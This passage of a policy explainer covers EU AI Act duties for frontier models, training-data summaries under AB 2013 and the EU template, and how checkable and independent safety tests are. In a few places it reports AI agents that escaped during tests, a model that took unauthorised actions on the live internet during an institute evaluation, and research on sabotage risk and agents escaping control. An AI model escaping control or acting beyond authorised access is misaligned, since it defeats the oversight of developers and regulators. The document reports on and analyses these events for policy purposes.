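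### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold in the American state laws, is at nearly ten times the European one. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, which can be before training ends. The developer can try to show that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, so it could cover a powerful distilled model that no American compute rule would cover.

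The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarises the further duties in Article 55. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, also called red-team testing. A developer that ran no tests, as the 2023 order allowed, would break EU law. Article 55 does not require the developer to use outside testers.

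The threshold of 10^25 operations already looks low. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules described below assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise it. If it doesn't, its staff will spend much of their time reading about models that are far behind the frontier.

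### The safety framework and the model report

Article 55 is only a few lines long, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail one way to comply with it. The code's longest chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for two main documents from developers of systemic-risk models.

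The first is a safety framework. As in California, the developer writes its own, but the Code requires more specific content. The developer must set measurable levels of dangerous ability for each main type of risk, including at least one level the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each level would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest level its models have reached so far. The developer sends the full text to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

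The second document is a model report, which the developer must send to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. If a developer tests whether its model could help an amateur grow a pathogen, for example, the report must give every result that matters for understanding the risk. It must also explain what tasks the testers set, how they scored the answers, how they tried to draw out the model's full ability, and how scores compared across versions of the model. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let officials judge whether the scores were fair, and no American law gives officials a right to such samples.

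The report also outlines the model's training methods and data, and describes security measures and the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

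The public gets much less, because developers must publish summaries of both documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A developer could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office can assess the risks without the public's help. California's duty to publish risk summaries has no such condition.

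### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

The Code goes beyond Article 55 by committing developers to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. It defines an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify, while a firm with thirty clients might, but the Code doesn't specify what percentage of income can come from one developer.

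Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and past results. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, which is about four times what Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations:

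- **The model is no riskier than an earlier one.** It must score no higher than a suitable reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and raise no new way for harm to occur. This suits a small, cheap version of an existing model, but a new flagship will rarely qualify because developers release flagships in order to beat the old scores.
- **The developer could not find anyone qualified.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

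The second exception is easier to abuse because the developer judges who is qualified and can reject an evaluator for weak information security. A company avoiding scrutiny could probably find a reason to turn down most small nonprofits. If it ended up with no evaluators, it would have to justify that in its model report, so the AI Office would at least know to ask about it.

The Code gives more rights to researchers who test a model after release. Developers must give a suitable number of them free access and must not retaliate against them for publishing, as long as the researchers follow rules on security and responsible disclosure. Developers normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code sets no similar limit for evaluators working before release, so a developer may be able to hold back those evaluators' findings until after launch.

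### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

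A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duties, and Article 53 requires it to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. xAI must therefore do this for documentation and copyright, and Meta must do it for everything the Code covers.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He had a point about outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. The Commission could reply that a developer can hardly show it has properly assessed a severe risk if only its own staff have examined it. The Commission has not yet had to defend that argument in court, so it remains unclear whether a company that has not signed the Code can lawfully rely on internal testing alone.

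Outsiders already use the Code to judge companies that never accepted it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared outside testing of models from eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies, with the Code's standards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

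The European Commission's power to evaluate models brings the EU closer to independent evaluation than any American law does for the US. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted detailed procedures for these evaluations on 20 July 2026, including access to models through the interfaces that software developers use. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It does not seem to have announced any such evaluation yet.

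The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties in Article 53 unchanged. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules were postponed to December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Developers of models that reached the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Article 53. Until then, those models can remain on sale without the documentation that newer models need.

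The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some requests were about safety. Others were about copyright and transparency, particularly those sent to companies that had published no training summary.

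The summer's break-ins made the requests more urgent. Under the Code, a developer should make an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The July attack on Hugging Face clearly fits that description, whereas California's law requires a report only if the agents deceived their developer. Euractiv, which covered the first requests in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the Act.

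By October, the AI Office had judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Its questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In November, the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

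The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers doubt the Act applies to agents that escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an escape well. The Commission's better argument may be that the companies failed to assess risks they were already responsible for. Both signed the Code, which commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, and the argument would be stronger if the models involved were already on sale in Europe. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the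 Commission has declined to say which versions are available there.

The Commission has warned of strong measures but has not fined any developer under these rules. In September its spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

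### Three readers of the same model

If an American developer that has signed the whole Code trained a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold it in Europe, then a citizen, a company building on the model and the AI Office would each be entitled to see different information about it.

| Subject | A citizen | A company building on the model | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Nothing | Yes, subject to trade secrets | Yes |
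| Training compute | Nothing | Nothing specific | Yes |
| Training data | A public summary | Type, origin and filtering | The same, with its size and how the developer obtained it |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | A summary, if publication is necessary | Whatever it needs to understand the model's limits | Results, methods and samples |
| Outside evaluation | Perhaps a mention | Nothing specific | Any available reports, or the reason there are none |
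| Serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing specific | Reports within 2 to 15 days |

Citizens will never see most of what developers must document, so they benefit only if the AI Office reads the documents and acts on them. That depends on its staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. In November three civil society groups warned in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The warning is fair, since a random sample of a model's answers helps an official only if she can trust that the developer chose it at random.

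People outside the AI Office can prompt it to investigate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes separate channels for complaints about AI systems, for companies that build on a model, and for people who work with developers. Only the last accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An employee who knows that the company left a bad result out of its model report is better placed to expose the omission than an outside reader.

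### Whether European filings fill the American gap

The EU's documentation requirements mostly don't give American officials the information the Commerce Department would have collected under the 2023 executive order. The EU's AI Office now receives much of that information, and for many more models. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the filings, and the Commission can share them with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality agreement. No such agreement with the United States seems to exist for these filings, so American officials could know less about an American company's model than EU officials do.

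The American public gains a little more, because Americans can also read the summaries that companies post online for Europeans, including the training summary, which no US federal law requires. Independent American researchers may gain too, because the Code's definition of an evaluator doesn't require them to be based in Europe. Even without learning anything new, Americans could benefit if the AI Office makes a developer fix a fault in a model it sells in both Europe and the United States.

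These gains depend on the developer offering the model in Europe. A developer that launches first in the United States owes the AI Office no model report until it launches in Europe, and it may never owe one if it doesn't offer the model there. If it gives a preview to 20 American companies, as could happen under the current federal framework, the weeks when the model is most closely watched might pass before the report is due.

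### South Korea's narrower duty

Prabhakar and colleagues note that South Korea has a comprehensive AI law. Since January 2026, it has required companies whose systems exceed a training-compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to send the results to the science ministry. Article 55 also requires both assessment and reporting, but the Korean law requires nothing as detailed as the EU's model report. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000. That is negligible for a frontier developer, so compliance will depend largely on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

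## What a summary of training data tells the reader

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, and California's AB 2013 has required something similar since January 2026. These summaries are most of what the public has a legal right to read about training data.

### What "disclosing the training data" can mean

A developer can disclose its training data by publishing all of it or a sample. It can also keep the data private and answer questions about whether it contains a particular work, which computer scientists call membership queries. For example, a novelist could submit her book and learn whether the developer trained on it. Other disclosures describe the data without giving access to it. The developer can name its sources, such as particular websites or archives, or describe categories, such as news or source code.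 Or it can state only how much data it has and how it collected it.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, match forms of disclosure to people's reasons for wanting them. They conclude that a copyright holder needs a membership query, which is a way to check whether a particular work is in the training data. If a developer discloses that it used "fiction", a novelist learns only that her book might be in the data. It would help her more if the developer named the source, provided she could search it herself.

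A person who wants to know whether a company used her personal data also needs a membership query, which checks whether particular data was in the training set. Almost any model trained on the web will have processed somebody's personal information, so a summary that confirms this doesn't tell her whether hers was included. Researchers at UCLA and USC asked companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for data used in AI training, but none of the replies addressed that request, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

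A researcher studying bias needs the full data or a large random sample to see which groups the data represents. Even then, the researcher can't tell how the model treats those groups, because a developer can give scarce examples extra weight during training. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody yet understands well how development choices affect fairness in use. It calls for developers to fund or enable tests of that link as well as disclose information.

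A safety evaluator wants to know whether the training data contained the questions in her test, which a membership query would tell her. She also wants to know whether the developer removed material on subjects such as growing pathogens. If she trusts the developer, a good description of the filtering might be enough.

### What the two laws require

AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), it applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. A firm that adapts another company's model may therefore also have to publish a summary, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The duty covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to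 federal bodies.

Developers must write the EU summary using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Subject | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three size bands for each of text, images, audio and video |
| Kinds of data | General characteristics or labels, and how the data serves the system's purpose | Types of content and languages |
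| Sources | "Sources or owners" of the datasets | Large public datasets, crawlers and the most heavily scraped domain names; descriptions of the rest |
| Copyright and licences | Whether the data includes protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it | Whether the developer licensed data, and how it respected opt-outs |
| Personal data | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer trained on its users' data, and from which services |
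| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | How it removed illegal content |
| Dates | When it collected the data and first used it | When it crawled the web, and the latest date of collection |
| AI-generated data | Whether the developer used any | Which models produced it |
| When due | 1 January 2026, then before each release or substantial modification | By the model's launch in the EU; 2 August 2027 for models launched before 2 August 2025 |
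| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under a general law | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's law requires only a "high-level summary" covering the items on its list, and it does not define "high-level", as Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. An earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. Shen and colleagues trace the weaker wording to objections from industry groups, partly about trade secrets. The law has no trade-secret exemption, so a developer that wants to protect a secret has to write vaguely or, like xAI, challenge the law in court.

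The Commission dealt with trade secrets by requiring different levels of detail for different sources. For data licensed from rights holders, the developer must disclose only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. The developer does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

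The template is most detailed on public datasets and scraped websites, but its thresholds leave a lot out. A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training. A company that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only those larger than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion. The company could cover it with a general description, and a novelist whose book was in it would have no dataset name to search for. *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, by the Danish rights-holder group Rettighedsalliancen, criticises this threshold.

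The rule on scraped websites is stricter. A large developer must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content it took from them, so a company that scraped five million domains would list 500,000. Smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rights holders' questions about particular domains that are not on the list, which would be a limited kind of membership query.

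If developers train a model on additional data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form properly, but it won't investigate whether the developer used a particular book.

### Two summaries from OpenAI

OpenAI has published documents under both laws. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's European launch. It follows the Commission's form closely, and some of the answers are informative. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It named its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block future visits. It also disclosed that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had produced some of the training data, and that experienced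 professionals had helped create examples of their work.

The answer about websites is much less informative. The template requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI described kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A newspaper can't tell from this whether OpenAI scraped its articles.

The only public dataset OpenAI named is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The archive comes out in dated editions, and OpenAI didn't specify which it used, so readers can't look up the pages. OpenAI also ticked the boxes for public datasets of images, audio and video but named none. Under the 3 per cent rule, that is correct only if it used at least 34 datasets of each type, because 33 datasets of 3 per cent each make up only 99 per cent. OpenAI may have used that many, but outsiders can't check.

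On licensing, the template offers two boxes, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to private archives. On user data, OpenAI answered "no" to whether it had trained on people's interactions with the model and "yes" to interactions with its other products, which include ChatGPT. It presumably took "the model" to mean GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet on sale. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would be misled.

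The novelist learns little from OpenAI's description of the text, which mentions web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code, but not books, and ends with "other text". The bias researcher learns that English coverage is "strong", but gets no percentage. The safety evaluator learns that OpenAI filtered the data for "quality and safety", but not whether it removed benchmark questions or material about pathogens.

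OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is far shorter, covering all the company's public systems in five brief paragraphs. It gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and does not name the owner of any dataset. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether its data includes copyrighted material, and OpenAI says that some of it "may be protected by copyright". It answers similarly about personal information. A reader who already assumed that OpenAI had trained on the open web would learn almost nothing new.

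The two documents also give different start dates. In the California document, OpenAI said its data collection began in about 2018. In the European one, it gave a crawling period that began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had archived, although that section of the template covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Public disclosure at least lets outsiders notice such a discrepancy and ask about it.

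Some other companies have given fuller answers. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's California document the most detailed of the three they examined, because Anthropic tried to address every item and gave some information about how it acquired and processed its data. Google's was about as brief as OpenAI's and covered products from Search to YouTube. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), from a much smaller company, gives its answers under numbered headings.

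### How well developers have complied in Europe

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) conducted the most systematic study of the European summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address or named its crawler. They marked each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, gave more weight to the important checks, and calculated scores for transparency and usefulness.

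A search in January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It did find five documents from other developers. The highest-scoring one, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus family of models, received 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which the company had not labelled as an EU summary, scored 33 and 25 per cent. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

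These scores don't measure legal compliance, because the researchers counted optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who gave extra detail. It is also easier for a developer with simple data to score well. Bria AI scored 95 per cent for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. One researcher did the scoring and another verified it, which is a weaker check than two people scoring separately.

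Many more summaries appeared as the Commission's power to impose fines approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before that power took effect, though the model had been on sale for months. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August and thought another 20 were missing. By early December its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models that apparently lacked one. The share of models without a summary had stayed at a little over a third.

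The count of models without a summary is preliminary, and some of them may not need a separate one. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be lawful if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. Maynard also notes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that there is no official register, so researchers may have overlooked some documents.

The quality of the summaries has improved less than their number has grown. The Lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ and a C, and most of the Claude models it has graded get a C and a D+. Two small models from the French company Pleias get an A+ for both. As of August, the Lab had found no developer that listed the specific websites it crawled, so the threat of fines seems to have led companies to file the form without completing its most useful field.

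### What neither law covers

Both laws cover data produced by other models, but AB 2013 only requires developers to say whether they used any. The EU template requires them to name the models if they are on the market, which could reveal that they distilled a competitor's model. Both laws also cover fine-tuning data, but neither makes developers publish the methods they used after pre-training, such as which answers they rewarded. Two companies that used the same data could publish identical summaries even if one trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons and the other trained its model to comply.

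Neither law requires a company to publish how much computing power it used to train a model, and the summaries don't give enough information to work it out. GPT-6 Astra's text band has no upper limit, and the template doesn't require companies to state the number of parameters. If someone guessed that the model had a trillion parameters, the usual formula would give a minimum of 6 × 10^25 operations for the text and no maximum.

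The laws also leave out the people who label data and write examples. A developer doesn't have to disclose which contractors it used, what the workers earned or how disturbing the material was.

### Three fallacies about disclosure

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training data rest on three mistaken assumptions. They call the first problem the specification gap, in which lawmakers require information that can't achieve their stated goal. AB 2013 was supposed to help consumers compare AI systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), and its supporters also hoped it would ease concerns about copyright and privacy. But a copyright holder needs a membership query, which checks whether a particular work is in the training data, and neither AB 2013 nor the AI Act provides one.

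A defender of the laws could argue that a summary only has to provide a lead, which is a good argument when the summary names its sources. If a developer named a pirate library, a novelist whose books were in it would have grounds to sue, and a court could order the company to open its data. A US court has already let copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data. A summary that listed only "other text" would not give the novelist enough to build a case.

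A membership query that searches for exact passages would miss a translation or a paraphrase, and models can sometimes reproduce a passage that was not in their training data by joining fragments of other texts. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The European Commission is reviewing whether rights holders have enough information, and may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

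The enforcement gap comes from assuming that companies will disclose accurately because the law requires it. Shen and colleagues compare training summaries with American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as an example to follow. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

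AB 2013 looks even weaker. It names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would have to use California's Unfair Competition Law. A copyright holder could sue under that law only if the failure to disclose had cost her money, which is harder to show than copying. Because an honest summary could help her win a much larger copyright case, a developer might sensibly prefer to risk the $2,500 penalty.

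Summaries multiplied in Europe once fines became possible, which suggests that part of the enforcement gap comes from the way California wrote its law, AB 2013. Accuracy is harder to enforce than publication, because outsiders can't reliably work out from a model's answers what it was trained on. The EU's AI Office can at least compare a summary with the developer's confidential documentation, but AB 2013 gives no California agency an equivalent power to demand that documentation.

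The impact gap is the assumption that accurate information will change how companies behave. Consumers may not understand the information, and they may have no alternative if every good model was trained on the same scraped web pages. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After US law required food makers to label sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a maker risks less by over-reporting an allergen than by omitting it from the label. A developer can over-report in much the same way by writing that all its datasets "may include copyrighted material".

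This argument is the least convincing of the three because it relies too much on consumers. Shen and colleagues want laws to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret disclosures for everyone else, and the AI Accountability Lab is already doing that work. Some disclosures are also useful without pressure from customers. A publisher that learns a crawler's name can block it right away, but in August the Lab found that some companies, including Mistral, had left the name out.

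## What makes a safety test checkable and independent

A safety test is checkable if the developer's account of it lets an outsider judge whether the result supports the conclusion. This is separate from whether the test is independent. For example, an in-house team can publish every detail of a test it designed, ran and marked itself, while a government institute can test the same model and publish nothing.

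### What a reader needs to know about a test

In 2025 a group of researchers drew up a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers only benchmarks, though most of it would suit a test of hacking ability too. For each test, a developer should report:

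- the threat it has in mind, such as an amateur trying to grow a pathogen, and the score that would point to a dangerous ability or rule one out
- how many questions there were and of what type, how the testers marked them, and one example with an answer
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were active
- how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, for instance with tools, better instructions or repeated attempts
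- typical scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty
- how human experts did on the same test, and who they were
- what the developer concluded, what result would have proved it wrong, and whether anyone disagreed

The testers' effort matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Some details of the testing could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show those details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement instead.

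*Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer and colleagues, is a checklist for the circumstances of an evaluation, such as what data and computing power the evaluators had and whether anyone reviewed their work. A reader should trust the same reassuring score less if the evaluators had four days and no access to earlier results than if they had a month and could question the staff.

### Two scores of 40 per cent

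Suppose two developers each report that a model scored 40 per cent on a 100-question test of fixing failed virus experiments, but differ in what else they disclose.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Our latest model" | The version on sale, with its exact identifier |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Off |
| Effort | Not stated | Web search, and the best of several sets of instructions |
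| Refusals | Not stated | None |
| Human experts | Not stated | 65 per cent |
| Dangerous score | Not stated | 55 per cent or more, fixed before the test |

A model that answered a different 100 questions of the same kind would probably get a slightly different score. The usual estimate of that uncertainty is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

With a score of 0.4 and 100 questions, the margin is about 0.096, so the model's underlying ability is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. The top of that range is below 55, so B can reasonably conclude that its model fell short of the dangerous score on this test. With only 20 questions, the range would have been about 19 to 61 per cent, and B could not have concluded that.

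Developer A may have tested its model with the safeguards on. If the model refused 50 of the 100 questions and the testers marked each refusal as wrong, it got 40 right out of the 50 it attempted, or 80 per cent. Anyone who later got around the safeguards might have a model that outperforms the experts. But a weak model that guessed some of the answers on a multiple-choice test could also score 40 per cent overall. A reader can't tell these cases apart, and so can't judge from the score whether the model is dangerous.

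B has still shown only that its model did worse than experts on one test, with the help that B's testers thought to give it. Other people might also set the danger line lower than 55.

### How real reports compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked companies that already disclosed a lot, and the companies wrote the cards before the standard existed. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately. All three researchers settled the differences and then asked the companies to flag any mistakes.

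At least one system card fully met each of eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No card met the remaining seven. Individual tests usually met far fewer criteria than the cards did together. One OpenAI test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. By the same measure, Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23 and Google's best met 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of its testers' effort, or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

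Some of the omissions would have misled a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one right answer, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires the model to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

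Three system cards are a small sample, and developers may have improved since. The study also left out red-team tests and experiments that measure how much a model helps real people. But the sample leans towards the most open companies, so it probably makes the industry look better than it was in early 2025.

A perfect report would also lose much of its value if the developer had since changed the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) asked 29 questions about how nine developers disclose changes to models that outsiders use over the internet. One of them scored the developers and the other checked the evidence. The developers averaged 44.4 per cent of the possible points, with totals ranging from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none of those seven gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using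 was the one tested.

DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. It recorded an upgrade in its public changelog, but a customer who relied on the name alone would not have known which model had answered. A developer can also change a filter or the model's hidden instructions without changing the model itself. After any of these changes, Developer B's 40 per cent, though carefully measured, might describe a product that is no longer sold.

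### How much access evaluators get

STREAM measures how fully a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests were good or the report was true. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Finding that sort of problem requires an outsider, and what outsiders can find depends on their access.

Anyone with an account can test a public product without an invitation, and can usually publish what they like. But these testers can start only after launch, and the product's safeguards obstruct their tests. They may also be breaking the developer's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage it. They propose a legal safe harbour for people who run benchmarks in the public interest.

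Early access lets an evaluator test a model before its launch. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the tests, earlier trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

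Government institutes also work at this level, mostly by agreement with developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, and the institute published its own report of the incident on 4 August. The incident was awkward for both the developer and the institute, so the report is a useful sign that the institute can publish bad news. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on developers' consent and has published less.

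Deeper access includes internal documents and staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview employees. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it saw five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might escape control, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such access lets an evaluator question the company's reasoning, but the evaluator still mostly sees what the company decides to show it.

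Anthropic went further on 15 October, when six METR staff began using its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team does, the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Evaluators with this access can look for information that nobody thought to give them.

An evaluator with more access isn't necessarily freer to publish. 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement, but a company without a veto can still remove confidential details.

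### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

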